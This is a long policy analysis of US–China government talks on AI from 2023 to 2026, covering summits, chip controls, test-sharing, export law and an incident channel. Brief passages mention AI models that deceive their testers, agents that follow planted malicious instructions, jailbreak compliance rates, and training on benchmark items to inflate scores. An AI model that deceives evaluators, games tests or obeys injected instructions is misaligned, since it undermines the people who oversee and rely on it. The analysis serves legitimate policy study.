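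The last difference is how much the two sides wanted the talks. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American and Soviet leaders had a vivid idea of what they were trying to prevent, and Moscow returned to negotiations in 1985 even though the missiles that had prompted its walkout were still deployed. In Spagnolo's terms, arms control had considerable slack enforcing power. Parity also helped, because Moscow could accept a freeze once doing so no longer meant staying behind permanently. Beijing is still well behind in computing power, so it has less reason to accept equal limits than Brezhnev had in 1972, whatever it thinks of the risks.

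## Government talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held two formal rounds of talks on AI, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one alongside the trade negotiations of September 2026. Their presidents have also raised the subject at most of their summits since 2023. A third round was due in November 2026, but neither government seems to have announced that it took place. This record is short compared with three decades of arms control, so a single cancelled or delayed meeting matters a lot.

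### Bletchley and Woodside

The British government invited both countries to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the opening, 15 days after Raimondo's department had tightened the chip controls. Their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but committed the signatories to little beyond research and further meetings. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test new models before release.

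Two weeks earlier, on 18 October, Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which proposed discussing a governance body within the United Nations. It also objected to exclusive groups and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had issued its new chip rule the day before, probably too late to shape the text, but the phrase fits the 2022 controls. Beijing had therefore made its complaint about chips part of its position on AI governance before the two governments held any talks.

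Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to start government talks on the risks of advanced AI. Xi complained that American export controls were an attempt to contain China's development, and Biden answered that he would keep restricting technology that could threaten American security. Neither leader made the AI talks conditional on the other's actions on chips.

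### Geneva

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team at Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team. According to Geopolitechs, China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planning agency and internet regulator took part in a supporting role. The mismatch that MacCarthy and Schonander blame therefore looks a little less complete, since China sent technical agencies, though diplomats were in charge.

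The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against the chip controls. They also disagreed about who should set the rules. Beijing wanted the United Nations at the centre, while Washington avoided words like "rules" and "standards" and spoke of building global consensus. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no project. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive" and Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Hass later called the meeting "shambolic", which is hard to reconcile with the official descriptions, but governments seldom call a meeting a failure when they want another.

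In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold a second meeting on AI. It had not happened when Biden left office five months later.

On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden raised tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods, taking the rate on electric cars to 100%. A week earlier, Washington had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. The tariffs came out of a review that American law requires every four years, and there is no sign that anyone timed them to coincide with the talks. The Chinese delegates still attended, and their complaint there was about the restrictions on AI that Washington had begun 19 months earlier.

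### Lima

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima. They affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Geopolitechs notes that leaders of the two countries had never agreed on this before.

The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva round with producing the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The round may have helped, but American arms control officials had been pressing Beijing and Moscow for such a commitment for some time, following a similar pledge by the United States, Britain and France. The commitment was also easy to make, since neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have planned to let software launch a nuclear weapon.

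Sixteen days later Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, and Beijing banned mineral exports to the United States. Neither government withdrew from the statement, then or during the tariff war of 2025. In October 2026, Chinese state television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) still listed it among the two countries' agreements. However, a declaration needs no meetings or staff to stay in force, so its survival is weaker evidence of cooperation than the survival of a working channel would be.

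### Why the talks lapsed

Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva round and the next round of talks. The change of American president explains the lack of talks for most of that time better than the chip controls do. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February 2025 his vice-president, JD Vance, warned an AI summit in Paris against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, which China signed. That September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

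The two governments had opportunities to talk. Their trade negotiators held at least five rounds in 2025, though when technology came up it was mostly chips, as Geopolitechs observes. Beijing also appears to have been willing to discuss AI. China's official account of the Busan summit in October 2025 listed AI as a promising area for cooperation, three weeks after Beijing had announced its most sweeping rare earth rules. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the government dialogue to resume, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. This suggests that the chip controls did not end the dialogue, because China, as their target, would probably have been the side refusing to talk.

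This does not explain the eight months between the Geneva talks and Biden's departure, when the administration that had started the talks was still in office and both sides had agreed to continue. The reason may simply be that a departing administration has little to offer. The trade war may also have prevented some talks in 2025 by taking up senior officials' attention. Nobody has published the internal records that would settle either point.

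### Meetings outside government

Experts kept meeting while officials did not. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023, before any official round. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and moved to Beijing in March 2024 and Venice in September 2024. In their Venice statement, participants asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to require developers to show that their systems are safe. Participants met again in Shanghai in July 2025, two months into the trade truce, and discussed models that deceive the people testing them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also kept to its schedule.

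American and Chinese scientists still met during the 2025 trade war, so bad relations alone cannot fully explain why officials did not. But the comparison is limited, because the people who attend such meetings already wanted to cooperate and do not answer to a legislature.

During the same period, China sought to set up its own international AI body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters and stressed access to AI for developing countries. Xi promoted the organization again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea, right after meeting Trump in Busan. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South,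 according to Asia Times (2026).

The organisation gives Beijing a forum that does not depend on relations with Washington, where it can discuss access to technology as much as danger. The United States has been doing something similar, and in November 2026 it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026) reports that, when asked whether this would affect the coming summit, the Chinese spokesperson Mao Ning objected to ideological lines and closed "small circles" and added that the two sides were in contact about the meeting. She did not threaten the summit, and her objection closely followed the language of Xi's 2023 initiative.

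### Why the talks came back

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Fear of what such models could do in the wrong hands is the most plausible reason the talks revived. In an interview during the visit, Bessent described the jump in ability that Mythos represented, then turned directly to his plan to discuss guardrails with the Chinese. He wanted a "protocol" to stop non-state actors from obtaining such models, and he ranked the coming AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, also pointed to Mythos in an essay published that week.

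But China had called for talks months before Mythos, and Trump had accepted the invitation to Beijing in 2025, so AI would probably have been on the summit's agenda in some form even without Mythos. Trump did not sound frightened. He told Fox News that AI was "mostly a great thing", and that it was "a little hard" to put up guardrails while competing, though he wanted some. Mythos does seem to have led a senior member of his cabinet to want something specific from the Chinese.

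Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators believed Washington asked for talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, particularly after the partnerships with 28 countries. But the leaders had agreed on a dialogue two months before China formed the partnerships, so the partnerships cannot have prompted that agreement. Bessent, by contrast, said the Chinese would talk because they were "substantially behind".

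Specialists in China mostly welcomed the agreement but wanted it kept narrow. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed extending the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and working out in detail how each country would assess the risks of AI in its nuclear command systems. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges on incidents and testing methods, provided China was not "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that Washington had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security to justify restricting cloud services, open models or the movement of scientists.

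Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen. The Pentagon's list of military-linked firms and China's blacklist of American ones both came out around the start of the four-to-eight-week period. This is the most likely case on record of a restriction delaying AI talks, but the evidence is weak, because neither government blamed the dispute and the two had not yet settled who would attend. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by 21 July officials were planning a September meeting before Xi's state visit. Washington imposed new tariffs in July, but the plan did not change.

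### September 2026

Bessent and He Lifeng's teams discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, on 19 and 20 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel. According to Asia Times, intellectual property protection was also expected to be on the summit's agenda, so trade questions had entered the AI talks after they moved to a new forum, as the Fudan analysis had predicted.

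Trump and Xi then met in Washington from 24 September and approved the SI Dialogue and the channel. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". Most of what the leaders announced dated from the weekend before. The results were modest, but the two governments now had a named forum and a deadline for its next meeting, which the Geneva round had never had.

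Beijing was vague about that next meeting from the start. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authority, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). It seems more likely that the ministry no longer runs the talks than that it is stalling.

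### Shenzhen and the missing round

In late October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen summit, The Star reported in *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 19 November Xi and Trump talked for an afternoon, with Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng among the Chinese officials present. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into exactly what it meant, according to BigGo Finance.

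The most specific result on AI came from Bessent a day later. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. One reported incident illustrates the danger. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that the forces preparing to board the ship stopped only when an officer checked the report.

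Unlike the Lima commitment, the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI does not appear in both governments' accounts of the meeting. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, but there is nothing about military decisions. So far, the understanding is known only from one American official's description of a conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work nine days after the summit.

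The November round of the SI Dialogue is harder to trace. According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not given a date for it on 17 November. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested topics for it in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) and still described it as scheduled for that month. No meeting or result seems to have been announced by early December.

The dialogue's second meeting may have been absorbed into the summit. The White House had promised an "exchange" by November, which Yonhap took to mean the meeting in Shenzhen (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the second meeting consisted of a few minutes of conversation between the presidents. The two governments may also have postponed it or held it without announcing it, although China announced the September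 session within days.

The evidence that Beijing dropped the round in response to the remote access rule is weak. If it did, this would be the first clear case of crowding out in this record. But the round had no date even before the rule appeared, and a delegation-level meeting that is still unscheduled with two weeks left in the month is already at risk of delay. Chinese officials condemned the rule but did not connect it with the AI talks. Telling postponement from retaliation would require a later statement or a new date.

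### What each government wrote down

The two governments describe the same meetings differently, and the differences have a pattern.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent describes a protocol against misuse by non-state actors; no formal White House announcement of a dialogue in the days after the summit | Foreign Ministry announces a government dialogue on AI, without topics |
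| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries "established" an SI Dialogue; next exchange "by November"; a channel for SI incidents | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue; next round in November; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent says humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi calls for AI always to stay under human control |

The White House also announced in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing's announcement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses only "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's Shenzhen readout attributes "artificial intelligence" to Xi and "superintelligence" to Trump. The difference matters because an incident line needs both sides to agree which systems it covers, and nobody has publicly defined either term for that purpose.

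The wording on the overall relationship moved in Beijing's favour. After the May summit, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September the American text also included "respect", a word Chinese officials use constantly. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that Washington advertised deals after the May summit while Beijing advertised a doctrine. On AI, American officials list practical tasks and Chinese officials state a principle. Xi had already used the same words about human control at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, according to CCTV News' *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), so the blandness of the Chinese text in November cannot be a reaction to that week's chip rule.

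### Trump's refusal and Bessent's list

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue does not mention testing before release.

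Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump warned against regulation. In September he had named the Justice Department as the main guardrail on AI, presumably meaning that prosecutors can act once somebody has broken the law. A government that relies on prosecution may not need to compare tests before release.

The two positions are partly compatible. Bessent says that everything American companies do with the government on safety is voluntary, and officials can describe voluntary tests to the Chinese without passing any rule. But if Beijing offered to require tests from its developers and asked for the same in return, Bessent could not match the offer unless Trump changed his mind. Abiri thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, and he also blames an idea that has become American policy for blocking this.

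China's support for AI rules is also limited. It prefers rules made by the United Nations or by its own new organisation, where the United States has little control, and Xi's repeated phrase about human control does not commit Chinese laboratories to anything specific. Because Trump openly refuses international rules, China can easily look more responsible without accepting inspections.

### The talks set against the restrictions

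The table sets each meeting beside the nearest large restriction.

| Talks | Nearest restriction | Timing of the talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | US tightens chip controls, 17 October | 15 days after | China attended and signed |
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | The same rule | 29 days after | Leaders agreed to start AI talks |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US raises tariffs on $18 billion of goods | Same day | Went ahead; no joint result |
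| Lima, 16 November 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory, 2 December | 16 days before | Nuclear statement remained in force |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Pentagon list and Chinese blacklist, June | About a month before | Dialogue agreed, but began at least ten weeks later than Bessent had predicted |
| Trade-team session and Washington summit, 19–25 September 2026 | US tariffs, July | About two months after | Both went ahead |
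| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | US files remote access rule, 16 November | Three days after | Went ahead; no written agreement on military AI |
| SI Dialogue round due in November 2026 | The same rule | Within two weeks, if held | No announcement that it met |

Some of this closeness in timing is coincidence. Washington announced about ten sizeable restrictions on China between October 2023 and November 2026, so a meeting on any date had a fair chance of falling within a month of one. A restriction that came after a meeting, as in December 2024, cannot have spoiled it.

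No government is known to have cancelled an official AI meeting over a restriction, even when the two fell on the same day. This matches the Cold War record and is better evidence in one respect, because these restrictions covered the technology under discussion. It is weaker evidence about the content of the meetings. At Geneva, the complaint about chips took up part of the two delegations' only day. The September session produced the most lasting institution of the eight entries, after two months without a large new American measure and with the truce about to be renewed. One calm autumn is a very small sample, but it is consistent with Xiao's advice that both governments avoid new restrictions just before a meeting.

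Talks may also hold back restrictions, as the late listing of Megaspeed suggests. But BIS filed the far larger remote access rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, so any effort in Washington to protect the talks was inconsistent.

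## Sharing methods for testing AI models

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent wants an exchange of "best practices" for testing models. That could mean anything from sharing a glossary to inviting the other side to query an unreleased model, and sharing a glossary would give away far less.

### What each side would learn

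The steps below run roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Step | What a government hands over | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| Terms and risk categories | The dangers it tests for, with definitions | What it worries about, most of which it has already published |
| Test protocols | Who tests, when, with how many attempts, and what counts as failure | How careful the testing is, and some ways of getting more out of a model |
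| Benchmark questions | The test items and their answers | What the testers know about the danger, and how to pass |
| Results | Scores for named models | How capable the models are and where their safeguards fail |
| Joint tests | Staff time and software, for work on the same model | How the other side's experts work and how good they are |
| Access to models | Use of an unreleased model, or a copy of its weights | Whatever testers can find by using it; with the weights, the model itself |

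Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards.

The United States and China have already taken part of the first step. They were among the 30 countries that worked on an interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, published in May 2024.

Sharing protocols reveals a little more. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to draw out its best performance, which they call elicitation, and some of their techniques are useful outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised scores on many tasks. Some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models.

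Benchmark questions become less useful for testing a model once its developer has trained it on them. If a model can answer 40% of a 200-question test and its developer trains it on half the questions, it gets those 100 right and about 40 of the others, and scores 70%. Training on a test of safeguards inflates the score in the same way, because the model learns to refuse the prompts it has seen. Questions about dangerous subjects can also help an attacker, because a good set of questions and answers on growing a pathogen lists the obstacles and how to overcome them.

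A government that receives test results can't easily check them. The sender might understate a model's hacking ability to hide a lead, or overstate its safety to avoid blame. One remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs the model and the test together and releases only the score. This lets the model's owner and the test's owner keep the weights and the questions secret from each other. Early demonstrations suggest that this can work, but no rival governments are known to have tried it.

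A tester who can question a model freely can train another model on its answers without having the weights, a practice called distillation. American developers already accuse Chinese competitors of doing this through public services. Capping the number of questions would reduce the risk, since distillation usually needs far more answers than a test does.

### Which kinds of cooperation look safest

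In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research by the risks rivals would face in working on them together. The column headings below are the four risks they considered.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
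| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols score best because they mostly write down what experts on both sides already know. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. It usually reveals less than an evaluation, which is meant to discover something new. But an inspector who comes to count chips may also see how a data centre is protected, and a partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find the flaws. Infrastructure, which includes shared testing software and shared computers, scores worst because it has so many other uses.

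Nothing scores above moderate, which is encouraging, but the ratings are judgements and leave out benefits, so an exchange that transfers hardly anything will always look safe. The rating for evaluations also combines different kinds of test. Testing whether a model produces false or biased text exposes few secrets, but testing whether it can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may require a government to explain what it knows about such attacks and weapons. Bessent wants the dialogue to keep these abilities from criminals and terrorists, so the tests most relevant to his purpose are also the hardest to share.

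None of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, and the worries listed are closer to those of the country in the lead. The list leaves out the worry Beijing is most likely to have, that Washington would use a shared test result to justify a new restriction.

Beijing's conduct in standards bodies causes similar unease in Washington. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies have promoted telecommunications standards that favor them, then relied on trade rules to apply those standards to foreign firms in China. They consider such misuse exceptional, but it shows that even a protocol can give some companies a commercial advantage.

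### Where the two countries' tests already agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* looks for subjects on which Chinese and American views already overlap, but does not assess how risky each would be to share. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government rules, standards and company papers on new models. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two researchers separately graded each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

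| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Weak robustness; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; poor cybersecurity | Model evaluations; attacking a model to find its faults; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
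| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The moderate grade for dangerous capabilities hides an important disagreement about the purpose of testing. In American documents, the test is whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than it would be with a search engine and a library. Chinese tests at the time mostly checked whether a model produced forbidden content, and one Chinese benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. A model that refuses every question about chemistry passes the Chinese test, but it may know enough to help a weapon-maker once someone has removed its safeguards. This matters a great deal for Chinese models, because anyone can download most of them. Exchanging scores would therefore mislead both sides unless they first agreed on what they were measuring.

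Parts of the comparison are now out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch under Joe Biden, and the largest source was an order that Trump has since cancelled. Chinese officials have moved closer to the old American position. One Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but dropped them from a later one. By September 2026, however, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and about AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

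*Promising Topics* recommends that governments discuss which national security dangers to test for and what level of ability should count as a red line. Standards bodies would handle ordinary product safety, such as reliability. This conflicts less with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues than it first seems to, because two governments can agree to test whether models can help with pathogens, and how often to test, without sharing any test questions.

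### What the law lets them share

American export law generally leaves published information alone, so CAISI could post a protocol on its website and Chinese testers could use it without a licence. Private help can require a licence if it involves "technology", which Mayer Brown (2026) explains as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Test questions about reliability almost certainly do not fit that description, but unpublished questions about making a pathogen might. Questions drawn from nuclear weapons work may also be secret under other laws, and an export licence would not make those shareable. American citizens also need permission to assist certain foreign military and weapons programmes, even when they use only public knowledge.

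Under the US rule on "deemed exports", quoted in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in California that showed controlled code to a visiting Chinese researcher would therefore be exporting it to China.

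In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended these ideas to the use of a model. On 12 June it told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, wherever that person was (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the requirement, including for deemed exports, on 30 June in a letter from Lutnick (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick said officials had spent the intervening time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

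The legal theory matters more for testing than the 18 days do. Commerce had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, is not an export. By that standard, a Chinese evaluator could question an American model hosted in the United States without a licence, unless another rule prevented it. Mayer Brown points out that the June letter contradicted this practice, and the Harvard essay questions whether access is an export at all. No court has settled the matter. Another such letter would also affect allies, because a requirement covering every foreign person would include testers at Britain's AI institute unless officials exempted them.

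The United States currently has no general export control on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained one, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described at the time. It applied to the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded models whose weights anyone could download and closed models weaker than the best of those. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November. Hamamoto (2026), writing for the Japanese company TIMEWELL, confirms that the separate entry for weights is no longer on the control list. The same document therefore tightened access to chips and removed the main legal barrier to handing over a model. The Commerce Department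 could still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some in large language models, agents and computing clusters, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Consultation closed on 15 November. The draft covers putting a model that contains restricted technology on servers abroad. It does not cover use through a website, an app or a programming interface, or technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. Exporters must already register certain transfers. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

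Under this draft, an American tester could still question a Chinese model online but might need Beijing's permission to run an unreleased one on an American computer. The ministry said one purpose was to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Washington has the same fear and has also responded with export rules. Both countries' rules could make it harder for their testers to study the danger together.

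### Nuclear rivals who shared safety techniques

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, and John McNaughton, a Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech in December 1962. Washington wanted Soviet weapons to be harder to fire by accident or without orders. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything sensitive about the weapons. How much the American designs mattered is less clear, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their warheads.

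The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who also worked on *Promising Topics*, examined such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that whether rivals can share a technology depends partly on how complex it is. They can share a simple device by explaining the idea, but a complex one requires specialists to work closely together, and they may reveal more than they intend. In the 1990s, when the locks had become far more complex, the United States turned down Chinese requests for help with them.

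By this reasoning, a rule such as "test for hacking ability before release, and again after each major update" should be easy to share, while a safeguard that depends on how one company trained one model should be much harder to share. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas some techniques that make a model safer also make it more useful.

The second precedent comes closer to a joint test. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons, but for more than a decade the two governments disagreed about how to measure them. Moscow preferred distant earthquake sensors. The Reagan administration wanted to bury a cable near the explosion and calculate the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's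 test site, in Nevada that August and in Soviet Kazakhstan that September. The two governments agreed on verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

American and Soviet scientists compared their measuring methods on real nuclear explosions without showing each other how the bombs worked. They brought instruments into each other's test sites while CoCom's embargo was still in force, which suggests that leaders can get around export rules when they want a test enough. But the two countries had already signed a limit on the size of nuclear tests and needed a way to check compliance. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI models, so a joint test would have less to verify.

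The only one of these examples that involved China turned out the worst. From the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese nuclear institutes on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to verify arms agreements. In 1998 they demonstrated their equipment together in Beijing. In May 1999 a US congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange collapsed. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade the same month, which also damaged relations.

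Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan, became the public face of the affair. He spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges, and the judge apologised to him. The accusations were about warheads and the joint work was mostly about protecting material from theft, but cooperation even on a shared danger became politically impossible to defend once the same laboratories were at the centre of a spy scandal. The allegations about Alice Huang and Nvidia in autumn 2026 had nothing to do with AI testing, but they could make an American official slow to approve a Chinese visitor.

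### Testing without an exchange

Each country already tests the other's public models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers but used some of the American models through their developers' services, which may add filters. Part of the difference may therefore come from those services rather than the models themselves.

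Lutnick presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if the measurements were sound, that is a poor way to start a technical exchange. Beijing has also tended to respond politically. When several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected that they were stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology, rather than explaining which tests were unfair and proposing better ones.

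China also has its own testers. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, including American ones. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. It launched the platform's second version in Shanghai in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's work does not bind Beijing, but it gives American specialists Chinese measurements to compare with their own. CAISI has offered less in return since June, when it was reportedly told to stop publishing evaluations.

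Joint testing between governments has so far involved countries on friendlier terms than the US and China. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. That November, an international network of such institutes, which China has not joined, ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 with software from Britain and Singapore. Because anyone can download Llama, no company had to give foreign officials access to an unreleased product.

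The same method would suit Washington and Beijing, which could each run an agreed public protocol on a single downloadable model and compare scores. Different scores would show that the two tests measure different things, which neither side can learn by testing alone. The exchange would disclose little and probably need no licence, but it would provide no information about the unreleased models that worry both governments most.

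The two sides have unequal reasons to bargain over access to each other's models. American testers can download most of the best Chinese models, so Washington already has for free the access that would be hardest to negotiate. Chinese testers cannot download Claude or GPT-6, so they have more to gain from an exchange, which gives Americans a reason to refuse one. That imbalance may shrink. AsiaOne reported that in July Chinese authorities talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. If Beijing restricts its best models, American testers will lose their current access, and Washington will have a stronger reason to offer something in exchange for it.

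## Reporting AI incidents across the rivalry

Comparing tests helps before a model does any damage, but after an accident governments need a way to tell each other what happened. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one. Bessent had proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

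Six days later both governments announced an agreement. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers it in one sentence, in which they "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident either. Bessent's original proposal covered only incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese text omits that limit, so the channel could in principle cover anything from an escaped agent to a faulty chatbot.

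Staffing also remains unannounced. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. In an 18 November commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) still described the channel as something the Shenzhen summit might bring closer. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the channel was working.

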